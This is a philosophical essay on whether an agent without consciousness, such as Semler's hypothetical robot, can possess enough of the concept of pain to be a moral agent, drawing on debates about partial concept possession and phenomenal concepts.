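# Partial possession of concepts and moral agency: must an agent know what pain feels like to know what it owes others?

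## What is being asked, and what is the argument?

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Ordinary adult humans are the standard example. A tornado that flattens a house has done nothing wrong, because it can't think about what it ought to do. Such thinking requires concepts, including the concept of wrongness and concepts of the things that make acts wrong, such as pain. A concept is a part of a thought that a thinker uses to think about a kind of thing. For example, the concept of pain is part of both the thought that the dentist is about to cause pain and the thought that aspirin relieves pain.

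People know pain both by feeling it and by understanding it as something that happens to others, with causes, signs and effects. An agent that had never felt anything could know pain only in the second way. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent would grasp enough of the concept to know what it owes others. The answer matters to a larger dispute about whether a being with no inner life could be a moral agent.

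### A robot without consciousness

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, starts from a thought experiment set in the future. A team of computer scientists recruits some philosophers to help build a robot that is a moral agent. The team can give the robot all sorts of sophisticated capacities, but not consciousness. The question is whether the robot can still be a moral agent.

Many philosophers accept, openly or tacitly, what Semler calls the consciousness requirement, which says that nothing can be a moral agent unless it is conscious. Semler picks out four capacities that seem both necessary for moral agency and most likely to depend on consciousness: intentional action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. For each, Semler argues that the team could build it without consciousness. The argument about pain is part of the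 discussion of moral concepts.

Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), which predates the article by a few months, instead describes a finished robot a hundred years from now that has beliefs, desires, intentions and moral concepts and lacks only consciousness. The article's building project is the better test. Someone who doubts that anything could have the concept of pain without ever feeling pain will reject the finished robot, because its description assumes that this is possible. In the building version, the doubter can let the work proceed and say where it fails.

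Semler's claim is about what is possible and does not depend on what any existing machine can do. In the thesis, Semler argues that the AI systems of the time were not moral agents, or even agents in the relevant sense, because large language models and reinforcement-learning systems lack the mental states needed for intentional action and show only minimal moral competence. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (Semler 2025), nonconscious moral agents are again a supposition about the future. Even if they existed, Semler thinks people would sometimes have good reason to prefer a conscious decision-maker, in cases that depend on relationships or on certain forms of responsibility. One can therefore accept that the robot is a moral agent and still prefer a conscious judge to pass sentence.

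The claim also concerns the capacity for moral agency, as opposed to each exercise of it. People often drive without any awareness of each press of the brake, and Semler uses this as an everyday case of nonconscious action. Suppose a driver brakes for a pedestrian in that way. The case suggests that a particular act can be a proper action, perhaps even a creditable one, without consciousness of it. It says little about the robot, because the driver is a conscious being whose attention happened to be elsewhere. Several earlier writers had denied that consciousness is necessary for particular moral acts. Semler's article defends something stronger, that a being could have no consciousness at all, ever, and still be the kind of thing that acts morally. (The thesis takes on the exercise question too, and argues that neither moral motivation nor moral guidance has to come from feeling.)

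Semler wants to allow for a moral agent with no consciousness anywhere inside it. Corporations are not a clear example, even though some philosophers count them as moral agents and few people think a company has feelings of its own. A company has conscious people in it, and a defender of the requirement can say that they supply whatever is needed.

### What the terms mean

Authors disagree about what "moral agent" means. Semler's thesis collects eight senses from the literature, among them having moral obligations, being accountable, being open to praise and blame, and acting competently in moral matters. Some definitions combine several of these. Vinit Haksar, in an encyclopedia entry that Semler discusses, defines moral agents as those we expect to meet the demands of morality, then adds accountability, duties, praise and blame without saying whether an agent needs all of them. Gary Watson's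 definition, as Semler reports it, puts competence first. Himma (2009), in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, takes duty and accountability to be linked by definition, so a being is accountable under any moral standards that apply to its behaviour.

It's not obvious that they belong together. Most parents would say that a six-year-old who hits her brother has done something wrong, though few would hold her fully to account for it. Because of cases like this, Semler's thesis separates deontic moral agents, who can act wrongly, from responsible moral agents, who can also deserve blame for it. A deontic agent must be able to act intentionally and have moral concepts, and a responsible agent must also be responsive to moral reasons and have moral understanding. The article does not use this distinction. It defines a moral agent as a "genuine source of moral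 action", roughly a being that can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible, which is the fuller sense with which this section began. Still, the distinction helps to show how far an argument about concepts could reach. If the robot has the concept of pain and the other moral concepts it needs, that helps to show that it can do wrong, but it doesn't settle whether anyone could rightly blame it.

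"Conscious" also needs defining, because it can refer to two different properties. A state is phenomenally conscious if, in a phrase that goes back to Thomas Nagel, there is something it is like to be in it. Ned Block distinguished this from access consciousness, which a state has when its content is available to memory, reasoning and other mental systems. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an access conscious state as one poised for direct control of thought and action. Someone who touches a hot stove can use the information that their hand is burning to pull it away, remember the stove and warn others. Those uses involve access consciousness, while the felt pain of the burn is phenomenal consciousness.

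Semler grants without argument that a moral agent needs access consciousness. The robot lacks only phenomenal consciousness. From here on, a "nonconscious agent" is one that acts on beliefs and goals but has no subjective experience. Such an agent can still register that someone is in pain, store that fact and reason from it.

The gap is narrower still for questions about pain. Carissa Véliz, one of the two supervisors of Semler's thesis and a leading opponent of its view, frames the issue in terms of sentience, meaning at a minimum the capacity to experience pleasure and pain. In *Moral zombies* (2021), she points out that there could conceivably be conscious experience without pleasure, pain or emotion. A being that saw colours and heard music, but to which nothing had ever felt good or bad, would be phenomenally conscious and yet know no more than the robot does about what pain feels like.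 If the robot falls short because it lacks that knowledge, so does this being.

The last term, "zombie", means an imaginary being that is just like a human except that it has no experiences. Philosophers introduced the idea to argue about physicalism, the view that everything is physical, so Véliz describes a zombie as a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. Semler, who isn't arguing about physicalism, uses a functional duplicate instead. It takes in and uses information as a human does, and so behaves as a human does, whatever it is made of. If this zombie touched a hot stove, it would scream and snatch its hand back without feeling anything.

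Semler uses the zombie, a being that works exactly as a human does but feels nothing, to show that correct use of a concept doesn't have to rest on feeling. The zombie will use concepts, including moral ones, exactly as a human does. That seems right as far as use goes. But someone who thinks felt pain is part of the concept can accept everything the zombie says about pain and still say that it has only the word, not the concept. The example therefore clarifies the disagreement but can't settle it. Semler also doesn't need the robot to be a zombie, since a machine could differ from humans in many ways and still have the capacities that count.

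### The argument about pain

Semler starts with toddlers. They act but aren't yet moral agents, which Semler attributes to their lack of moral concepts. It is hard to say exactly which concepts an agent needs. It needs some grip on what falls within morality, though not a correct moral theory. Semler names wrongness as an obvious requirement, along with concepts used in moral reasoning, such as pain and equality.

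In the thinnest sense, to possess a concept is to be able to have thoughts that contain it, however poorly one understands it. Semler also requires the ability to use the concept appropriately, accurately and in sophisticated ways. One sign of this is recombination. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. For moral concepts, a possessor should presumably also be able to tell a moral rule from a mere convention. Semler says explicitly that simple-minded use of a word would not be enough. But the requirements are all things an agent can do, and feeling is not among them. A critic may think that this already favors the view that moral agency doesn't require feeling.

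Semler uses that standard to sort concepts by how closely they depend on experience. Subtraction and atom don't depend on it at all, and equality doesn't seem to either. Sandpaper is a little closer, since roughness is something one feels, but a person who has never touched sandpaper can still know that it is rough. Promise may be similar. A person learns something from having a promise broken, but can have the concept before that happens.

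That leaves concepts whose whole content might seem to lie in an experience. Philosophers speak of phenomenal concepts, which on the usual view only someone who has had the experience can possess. Semler regards these as the best hope for the consciousness requirement. If any morally important concept is of this kind, pain should be. The argument that it isn't, or isn't wholly, takes up two short paragraphs of the article. Laid out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

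1. A moral agent must possess certain morally relevant concepts, and pain is one of them.
2. The concept of pain has a first-personal component, which consists in knowing what pain feels like. There is also a third-personal concept of pain, which people use in thinking about the pain of others.
3. A nonconscious agent could have everything that belongs to the concept of pain except the first-personal component.
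4. No one possesses any concept in its entirety, so the missing component does not by itself disqualify the agent.
5. What the agent does have is enough for it to know its obligations and how to fulfil them.
6. So a nonconscious agent can possess the concept of pain in the way that moral agency requires.

The wording of the conclusion matters. Semler concedes outright that the robot cannot fully possess the concept of pain. The claim is that it can possess as much of it as a moral agent needs. One might call this partial possession, having some of what belongs to a concept but not all. (Whether that is the right description, or whether the robot has the whole concept and merely understands it imperfectly, is itself in dispute.)

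In step 3, Semler supposes an agent who has every part of the concept of pain except knowing what pain feels like. These parts may not be separable, though. Perhaps people can think about the pain of others only because they have had pains of their own, in which case removing the first-personal component would remove the rest too. Semler answers this objection with the example of grief. A person who has never lost anyone can still have the concept of grief, and it would be strange to deny it.

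A person who has never grieved has usually been sad, lonely and frightened, and may well build the concept of grief out of those feelings. The robot has nothing comparable to build with. The example shows that someone can have the concept of a feeling without having had that feeling, but it leaves open whether someone who has never had any feelings could have the concept. Semler admits much the same limitation in the article's discussion of moral understanding. The people in the examples, Semler says, are conscious people who lack some particular experience, and since no nonconscious being with moral understanding exists, the claim that there could be one is to some extent speculative.

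Semler says the agent would know, among other things, that those who feel pain want not to feel it, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects the way individuals act. Véliz's case of a zombie standing on a woman's foot shows how an agent could use this knowledge. The woman asks the zombie to stop because it hurts. The zombie knows that she wants the pain to end and that causing pain is bad, and it can predict that she will wince, push it away and perhaps limp. From this it can work out that it ought to move, and that moving means lifting its foot off hers.

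Step 5 may be harder than it looks, because it depends on the one moral claim on the list, that causing pain is bad. That people in pain want it to stop, and that they wince and limp, are psychological facts an agent could learn by observation. The agent is supposed to know the moral claim from the start, as part of having the rest of the concept. If a being could know that causing pain is bad without ever having been in pain, Semler has much of what the argument needs. If people learn that pain is bad by feeling it, the list includes something the robot could not have learned in the same way, and Semler needs to explain how else the robot could learn it.

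### Two premises with different jobs

Steps 4 and 5 make different claims, but they are easy to confuse because they appear a few lines apart in the article and both answer the charge that the robot's concept is missing a part. Step 4 contains the incompleteness premise, which in Semler's words is that "no one possesses any concept in its entirety". Step 5 is the sufficiency premise, that the concept of pain without its first-personal component is enough for knowing one's obligations and how to fulfil them.

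The incompleteness premise helps Semler answer the objection that the robot can't be a moral agent because it doesn't fully possess the concept of pain. If the premise is true, nobody fully possesses that concept, so requiring full possession would mean that there are no moral agents. But this shows only that full possession can't be the standard. It doesn't show whether someone with the robot's particular gap can be a moral agent. A child who knows only that "pain" is a word on a medicine bottle also possesses the concept incompletely. Similarly, nobody knows all of medicine, but it doesn't follow that any particular person knows enough to take out an appendix.

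So the conclusion depends mainly on the sufficiency premise. One can drop the incompleteness premise and keep most of the argument, because if what the robot has is enough, it is enough whether or not anyone else has more, or has everything. One can't drop the sufficiency premise in the same way. Semler seems somewhat aware of this. In the thesis's section on moral concepts, Semler states the incompleteness premise and then says that the question is whether an agent without consciousness can possess moral concepts to the degree that moral agency requires. That section doesn't list what such an agent would know about pain. The list, and the claim that this knowledge is sufficient, are in the later article.

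The sufficiency premise also combines two claims, one about knowing one's obligations and one about knowing how to fulfil them. The first kind of knowledge includes, for instance, knowing that one must not hurt people needlessly. The second requires being able to tell when someone is in pain, and often how badly, because an agent that can't detect pain can do little to spare people from it. Semler says the robot could learn of a person's pain by being told, by applying a description of what pain involves, or from the brain activity that goes with it. Humans also rely on more than one source, and on this view what matters is that the agent gets the information. Semler says less about severity. An agent choosing between two people who both need help has to know whose pain is worse, and nothing in the list of things the robot knows guarantees that it could.

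On Semler's account, the robot knows what the morally relevant concepts are and how people use them, and it can have moral beliefs and moral knowledge. Semler then places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks this isn't enough to put the robot under obligations, who should explain what the missing feeling would add. Semler offers two ways of taking the article's overall conclusion: that the robot would meet the standard for moral agency, or, more cautiously, that defenders of the consciousness requirement now have to say exactly where it falls short. The passage on pain, taken alone, supports the cautious reading better, because it states and illustrates the sufficiency premise but does not argue for it at any length. The more recent *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) holds that an AI system can perform moral reasoning without subjective experience, but it also leaves open whether full moral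 agency requires consciousness.

Véliz accepts the challenge to say what is missing. On the opposing view, an agent can understand what it means to inflict pain only if it has felt pain itself, though not necessarily every kind. The zombie standing on the woman's foot will step off when she asks, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason she gave.

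## Does anyone possess a concept completely?

Semler has a reply to critics like Véliz in the incompleteness premise, that no one possesses any concept completely. This reply doesn't depend on what the feeling of pain might teach anyone. Semler states the premise in one sentence, without argument. It sounds right, since hardly anyone could say exactly where discomfort ends and pain begins, or how an anaesthetic works. But "any concept" includes "and" and "seven" as well as "pain", and whether the premise is true depends on what it takes to possess a concept and what it would be to possess one completely.

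### What it takes to have a concept

Semler's working standard, appropriate and accurate use, would by itself credit too many things with concepts. A parrot that squawks "red" at all and only red cards is using the word accurately. Semler therefore also requires the ability to recombine concepts, as with the cute dogs and scary cats, which the philosopher Gareth Evans called the generality constraint. The parrot presumably fails because it can't think that blood is red, or that the card is heavy. But the constraint doesn't specify how much someone must know about a thing to have the concept of it. Someone who believes that whales are fish can still combine the concept of a whale with every other concept she has.

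Christopher Peacocke required more in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). He held that an account of a concept must say what a thinker has to do to possess it, which he called the concept's possession condition. His standard example is conjunction, the concept English speakers express with "and". Jerry Fodor quotes the condition for conjunction in *Unpacking a dog*, in the London Review of Books. A thinker must find three inferences "primitively compelling", and must do so because of their form: from "A and B" to A, from "A and B" to B, and from A together with B to "A and B". For example, someone who hears that it is cold and raining doesn't have to work out that it is raining.

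On a theory like this, it is hard to see how anyone could have part of a concept. Verdejo (2018) explains why in *Fully Understanding Concept Possession*. Suppose that the conditions for possessing a concept make it the concept it is, and that they are also conditions for understanding its content. Then someone who meets only some of them has a different concept or none, so everyone who has a concept understands it fully.

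Verdejo rejects that conclusion, and the counterexamples are good ones. Sponges are animals, and plenty of people don't know it. If only those who know exactly what counts as an animal had the concept, then perhaps only biologists would have it, although small children seem to manage. Experts can also go wrong. John Dalton, who founded modern atomic theory, knew as much about atoms as anyone of his time and believed that they were indivisible. If that mistake meant that he lacked the concept of an atom, then physicists who say that atoms can split aren't disagreeing with him, which is absurd. (Verdejo notes that Peacocke himself later seems to have allowed for possession with partial understanding.)

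There is room for both a demanding and an undemanding notion of possession. Bealer (1998), in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, distinguishes a weak sense from a full one. In the weak sense, people possess a concept if they have beliefs, desires or other attitudes whose content includes it. In the full sense, they must also be free of misunderstanding (getting something about the concept wrong) and incomplete understanding (not knowing something about it, such as whether a contract has to be in writing). Nor can they count as having the concept only because others find it natural to describe them that way.

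Bealer takes full possession in this sense to be what people ordinarily mean by understanding a concept. Roughly, if a person who fully possesses a concept is thinking clearly and has the other concepts needed to pose a question about it, the answer that seems right to them will be true. Bealer's *Concept Possession* (1998) explains full possession as understanding, in this way, some proposition that contains the concept. A person can fully possess a concept without knowing most of the facts about the things it applies to. If even one person understands one concept this way, Semler's sentence is false when read in Bealer's sense.

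### Arthritis, elms and borrowed concepts

The main support for the undemanding notion comes from a thought experiment in Burge (1979), *Individualism and the mental*. It has three steps.

A man has many true beliefs about his arthritis. He has had it for years, it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and he would rather have it than liver cancer. He also comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the belief, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

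We can imagine the same man, with the same body, sensations and history of hearing and saying words, in a different community where doctors, dictionaries and informed laymen also use "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments, including the kind he has in his thigh.

The last step is to judge that this second man has no beliefs about arthritis. The word doesn't mean arthritis where he lives, and it's hard to see how else he could have picked up the notion. So the two men think different things although everything inside them is the same. Burge concludes that what people think depends partly on how those around them use words.

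The opening story is the important part for the question of partial possession. The first man believes something false about arthritis. He must be able to think about arthritis to believe this, so he has the concept, even though he is wrong about something he could have looked up in any dictionary.

Someone who finds this too generous can say that the man instead has a private concept of "tharthritis", a disease that strikes both joints and thighs. His belief about his thigh would then be true, and he would be wrong only about what the word "arthritis" means to others. Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, restates three of Burge's arguments against this move. Having a private concept wouldn't show that the man lacks the public one. If he lacked it, he and his doctor couldn't agree that he has arthritis in his ankles, since they would be thinking different things, and he would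 share no belief about the disease with a doctor in China who speaks no English. And if his belief had been true all along, he would respond to the doctor's correction by complaining that the doctor was quibbling about words, but he doesn't, and most patients wouldn't either.

Peacocke argued instead that the report "he believes that he has arthritis in his thigh" can be true because of the words the man uses and the people he defers to, even if he doesn't meet the condition for possessing the concept. Verdejo replies that Burge's claim was about the man's state of mind, not only about how others may describe it. Internalists believe that what a person thinks depends only on what is inside that person, and *Perfect Thinkers, Perfect Speakers and Internalism about Thought Content* (2023) argues that this commits them to requiring mastery of a concept for possession of it. Philosophers who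 still require mastery are probably in the minority, since according to Greenberg's *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought* (2007), Burge has convinced most philosophers that people can have thoughts involving concepts they haven't mastered.

Hilary Putnam's example involves ignorance rather than error. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He knew only that both were common trees that lose their leaves. Yet if he had called the beeches in a park elms, he would have been wrong. Nothing he knew about elms made his word "elm" refer to them rather than to beeches, because he knew the same things about both. It referred to elms because other people can tell the trees apart, and he used the word as they did. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear or sell gold rings, but only a few can test whether a ring is really gold,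 and everyone else can talk about gold because those few exist.

Ball calls a concept deferential if people can have it by using a shared word and letting others, who understand it better, correct their use. Ball thinks the concept of pain is deferential too. A surprising number of people believe that nausea is a kind of pain. They can argue about it, and many would change their minds if corrected, so they seem to have the concept but to be wrong about what it covers. However, they have all presumably felt pain, so the example shows that someone can have the concept and make mistakes with it, but not that someone could have it without ever having felt pain.

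Deferential possession of a concept also does very little to help an agent act on it. Suppose the council tells Putnam to cut down the beeches in the park and spare the elms. He has both concepts and can believe that he ought to spare the elms, but he needs a botanist to tell him which trees they are. Similarly, an agent whose concept of pain was purely deferential might sincerely believe that it ought not to hurt people but have no idea which of its acts would hurt them. It could still get help, as Putnam could from a botanist. But if the robot's claim to the concept of pain rests on deference, most of what it needs to act well has to come from something other than having the concept.

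### Parts, degrees and poor understanding

Semler refers to a first-personal component of the concept and to an agent that has every aspect of it but one, which makes the concept sound like a set of parts. This description assumes that the set is definite, so that someone could in principle have all of it, and that one part can be missing without changing the others.

Semler's working standard, that having a concept is being able to use it well, suggests that people possess concepts to different degrees, as they speak French better or worse, rather than by collecting a fixed set of components. Possessing a concept completely would then mean using it without fault in every case. This view supports Semler's position better than the talk of components does, because a robot that was very good at noticing pain and predicting its effects might have more of the concept than a human who has felt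 plenty of pain but is oblivious to everyone else's.

On Burge's view, the man with the sore thigh has the same concept as his doctor, and has all of it, but he understands it only partly. Ball marks the difference by contrasting a concept with a conception, the collection of beliefs a person associates with the concept. McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, also denies that possession comes in degrees. A man who thinks only about football may be a poorer thinker than a polymath, but he doesn't possess his concepts any less.

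If that is correct, Semler's sentence is wrong as it stands, because anyone who has a concept has all of it. If the robot can think about pain at all, it has the same concept of pain as everyone else. But this doesn't show that the robot understands pain well, since Putnam had the concept of an elm even though he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. The question is then how well an agent has to understand pain, which philosophers usually discuss under the name of mastery.

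Ball's *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery* replies to Torin Alter in a dispute about an imaginary scientist who has never seen colour. Ball compares mastering a concept to mastering the piano. A complete pianist has speed and precision, interprets well, improvises, and can play with other musicians. Lesser pianists fall short in different ways. One plays with great feeling but can't manage the hardest pieces, another never misses a note but sounds wooden, and a third improvises brilliantly but can't read music. If we know only that a pianist has not fully mastered the instrument, we don't know whether she should practise her scales or whether she could sit in with a jazz band.

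According to Ball, mastery of a concept is just as mixed. It can include factual knowledge, the ability to recognise examples, skill in reasoning, links to other speakers, and knowledge of what certain experiences are like. Ball therefore doesn't deny that an agent that had never felt pain would lack full mastery of the concept of pain. But Ball objects that "lacks full mastery" is a catchall that explains almost nothing until someone says what is missing.

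In *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, Alter describes a person who has merely heard talk of prime numbers and so can't work out that there are infinitely many of them, however good her reasoning is otherwise. Ball replies with the example of a person who thinks that 1 is a prime number. She hasn't fully mastered the concept either, but she can follow Euclid's proof. If you multiply together the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any number on the list greater than 1 leaves a remainder of 1, so the result must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. The proof still works if she includes 1 on the list.

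### Is the premise true?

The incompleteness premise can mean at least three things. One is that, for any concept, no one knows every truth that involves it. This is obviously correct. Nobody knows, for example, how many headaches began in Lisbon last Tuesday. It holds even for "and", which occurs in infinitely many truths, most of which no one will ever consider. Heck (2026) similarly says in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that to understand a scientific phenomenon completely, a being would have to know every variable and condition in the system, like the all-knowing demon that the mathematician Laplace imagined.

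But nobody supposed that having the concept of pain required knowing about Lisbon. Alter says explicitly that even mastery of a concept doesn't require knowing everything about what the concept applies to. If the missing feeling were just another fact about pain that people don't know, it would be no problem for the robot. Semler's opponents think it is a very different sort of gap, and the fact that people have many other gaps in their knowledge of pain doesn't prove them wrong.

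The premise could instead be that no one can do everything that using a concept well involves. This is plausible for concepts of natural things. People fail to recognise sponges as animals, and botanists presumably sometimes misidentify elms. Friedrich Waismann gave a deeper reason in 1945, which he called open texture. Suppose a creature looks and purrs like a cat, but then grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Waismann argued that our use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether it is one, and that we can't close every such gap in advance because we can't foresee every possibility.

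Open texture supports Semler less than it seems to. If nothing about the concept of a cat settles whether the giant is one, then no one lacks an ability that a better thinker would have. The concept itself is unfinished, and a person could still possess all there is of it. Waismann also meant the idea to apply to empirical concepts, not mathematical ones.

Psychologists have studied how well people understand ordinary things and how well they think they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a method developed by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read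 an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Across several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. Later researchers found the same effect, known as the illusion of explanatory depth, in experts and in children.

The gap was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one possible explanation, that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work.

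These results are a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to understand zippers perfectly, but they are weaker evidence that people lack part of the concept of a zipper. Someone who can't explain how the teeth lock together can still recognise zippers, use them, and complain when they jam, and it isn't clear that the mechanism is part of the concept. Not hurting people also seems closer to following a procedure, such as cooking pasta, than to explaining how a can opener works. A person doesn't need to know how nerves carry signals to know that she shouldn't slam a door on someone's fingers.

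For a very simple concept, such as "and", it's hard to find any ability that people lack. In a well-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about Linda, an outspoken woman who as a student had cared deeply about social justice. Most judged it more likely that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which can't be right. Their mistake was about probability, not "and", since the same people would surely agree that if Linda is a bank teller and a feminist, then she is a bank teller.

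The most ambitious reading is that no one meets every condition that makes a concept the concept it is. Only this reading would make Semler's sentence surprising, but "and" is a serious counterexample to it. If Peacocke's condition is right, anyone who finds the three inferences compelling because of their form meets every condition that makes "and" the concept it is, and nearly every adult does. Peacocke's theory also requires people to meet a concept's conditions in order to have it, so on this reading no one would have any concepts, and moral agents would have no thoughts to act on.

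Timothy Williamson has attacked conditions of this kind, arguing against Paul Boghossian, who held that having the concept of conjunction requires a disposition to infer A from "A and B". Williamson described thinkers who are competent with a concept and yet reject an inference that supposedly defines it. In 1985, for example, the logician Vann McGee published a counterexample to the rule that lets one infer B from "if A, then B" together with A. Shortly before the 1980 American presidential election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. It was true that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. There was also good reason to believe that a Republican would win. But it seems wrong to conclude that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because the likely winner in that case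 was Carter. Whether or not McGee was right, no one thinks he failed to understand the word "if".

As Ball reports Williamson's cases, such thinkers are competent because of a mixture of general reasoning ability and their relations to how others think and speak, and no particular inference is essential. This counts against Boghossian's view, but it doesn't support the incompleteness premise. If there are conditions that make "and" the concept it is, ordinary people seem to meet them. If Williamson is right that there is no fixed list of inferences a thinker must accept, McGee isn't missing part of "if" by rejecting one. Either way, it's hard to see what all of us could be lacking.

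Invented concepts are even clearer cases of complete possession. Suppose someone makes up a card game and stipulates that a "flub" is any pair of red cards. She may not know the odds of drawing a flub or the best way to play one, but she knows everything that makes something a flub.

The premise that no one fully possesses any concept is true but unexciting if it is about knowing every truth, plausible for many concepts if it is about abilities, and probably false if it is about the conditions that make each concept what it is. Semler could drop the word "any" without losing much, since moral agency doesn't depend on fully possessing "flub". It would be enough if there were some morally relevant concept, such as pain, that no one fully possessed. That is easier to believe, since few people have felt a kidney stone and no one can always tell how much somebody else is hurting.

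### What follows from it

Even with that restriction, the premise rules out full possession as a requirement for moral agency, since otherwise there would be no moral agents. It doesn't settle which incomplete concepts are good enough.

Someone might know everything about white arsenic except that it kills people. She would know its chemical structure, its price, how it dissolves, and that it has almost no taste in soup. (She also couldn't know why poisoners used to buy it, since one gap of this kind tends to create others.) A child who has learned only that the powder in the tin will kill anyone who eats it knows far less about arsenic but, unlike the expert, knows to keep it out of the soup. The amount each of them knows therefore doesn't determine which of them knows how to avoid poisoning someone.

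Semler can reply that the robot differs from the expert because it knows that causing pain is bad and that people in pain want it to stop, which seem to be the counterparts of knowing that arsenic kills. That may be right, but the reply restates the sufficiency premise, and the incompleteness premise adds nothing to it.

Opponents of Semler can also choose a standard that people meet. On Alter's standard, mastering a concept of colour experience requires a command of it comparable to that of ordinary people who see colours. Someone who has mastered the concept can still misapply it sometimes and ask others about hard cases, and the boundary of mastery can be vague. A similar standard for pain would require a command of the concept comparable to that of ordinary people, nearly all of whom know what pain feels like. Most adults would meet this standard, but the robot would not. The incompleteness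 premise doesn't answer this objection, because the standard doesn't require complete possession.

But Alter proposed the standard to explain what someone learns on seeing colour for the first time, not to say who can have obligations. An agent might do without many things that ordinary speakers have. Ball thinks there is as good a case for saying that someone who has heard of elms but never seen one lacks full mastery of the concept of an elm. Such a person can still obey an order not to cut down the elm with the yellow tag. Anyone who holds the robot to the ordinary standard has to explain why feeling pain matters more to its duties than seeing an elm does to the woodcutter's.

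Someone can meet the ordinary standard for having the concept of pain and still not know what they owe others. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no pain relief, partly because many doctors doubted that newborns felt pain as adults do. Those doctors knew what pain feels like but were wrong about who could feel it.

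## Is the feel of pain part of the concept of pain?

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked whether someone who had never felt pain could understand the word "pain". He left the question open and asked how anyone could find out, and whether experience could settle it. If such a person used the word perfectly, some people would conclude that she understood it. Others would say that she had learned to use it very well without understanding it, and nothing she said could prove them wrong. To decide between these views, we need to know what the concept of pain includes.

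Most of the work on this question concerns colour, because of a thought experiment that Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has lived since birth in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television lectures she has learned every physical fact about human colour vision, including what happens in people's brains when they look at ripe tomatoes. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. It seems that she learns what it is like to see red. But she already knew all the physical facts, so Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical and that physicalism is false. (He later rejected the argument, but other philosophers kept on debating it.)

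Semler's robot knows about pain in roughly the way Mary knows about red before she leaves her black-and-white room. The robot's duties don't depend on whether physicalism is true, but philosophers also disagree about what happens to Mary when she first sees red. She might gain a new concept, or she might only get better at using one she already had, and the same two explanations are available for someone who feels pain for the first time.

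### Two concepts of one state

The idea that some concepts come only from experience is old. As Ball notes, Locke thought that nobody could form the idea of a scent he had never smelt, and Hume that a blind man could have no notion of colours. Many physicalists now use a version of this idea to answer Jackson. Someone can know that Mark Twain was a writer and later learn that Samuel Clemens was. She has a new thought, but the same fact makes both thoughts true, because Twain was Clemens. Similarly, Mary already knew that tomatoes cause a certain type of experience. When she has the experience herself, she gains a second way of thinking about that type, called a phenomenal concept, and so a new thought about a fact she already knew. Brian Loar's *Phenomenal States* (1990) is the standard source for this reply.

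Balog's *Phenomenal Concepts* contrasts phenomenal concepts with psychological ones, which pick out a mental state by its causes and effects. On this account, the psychological concept of pain would be, very roughly, the concept of a state that injuries cause and that makes people wince and take painkillers. The phenomenal concept picks out the sensation directly, as when a person with a headache thinks of her pain simply as *this feeling*. On the physicalist version of the view, both concepts refer to the same state. The robot can have all of the psychological concept while having none of the phenomenal one.

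It isn't obvious why a concept should require an experience, since people can think about dogs without having a dog's experiences. One explanation is that a phenomenal concept contains a sample of what it refers to, much as a quotation does. I can refer to the word "aardvark" by describing it as an early entry in the dictionary, or I can put it in quotation marks, which makes the word part of the expression that refers to it. On what Balog calls the constitutional account, a person who attends to her headache and thinks about how it feels has a thought that is partly made of the headache. Balog compares the experience to the ink in which the concept is written. This would explain why it seems impossible to be wrong in such a thought, since nobody could have it without the pain. It would also explain why the robot can't have the thought, since the robot has no pain for the thought to contain.

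But people also think about pain when nothing hurts. Papineau, in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, takes this as an objection to his own earlier version of the quotation model. Once Mary has seen red, she should be able to think, truly, that she isn't having *that* experience now. If the thought had to contain the experience or an imagined copy of it, she could never truly think that she was neither having the experience nor imagining it.

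Papineau's revised account starts with the example of seeing a bird in your garden. Your mind stores a sensory template, which later sightings reactivate. You can use the same template to think about that particular bird, its species, or the experience of seeing it. Which one you are thinking about depends on what kind of information you carry from one occasion to the next. For example, a missing claw is information about the particular bird, a taste for seeds is about the species, and going fuzzy when you are tired is about the experience. You can also copy what you know into a mental file that you can use without seeing or imagining anything. Papineau allows that you could go on thinking about the bird with this file even after losing the ability to recognise or picture it. He isn't sure whether pains count as perceptions, but he thinks people can form phenomenal concepts of them in much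 the same way.

This makes the gap between humans and the robot look smaller. Consider a woman who had a bad toothache forty years ago and can no longer recall how it felt. When she thinks about toothache, she uses a file. Papineau also says that language lets people open files on things they have never perceived, so the robot could have a file on toothache too. The woman's file began with a toothache and the robot's with a textbook, but the two may now contain the same information. If the woman can know that she ought to drive her neighbour to the dentist, it is hard to see why the origin of the robot's file would stop it from knowing such things too.

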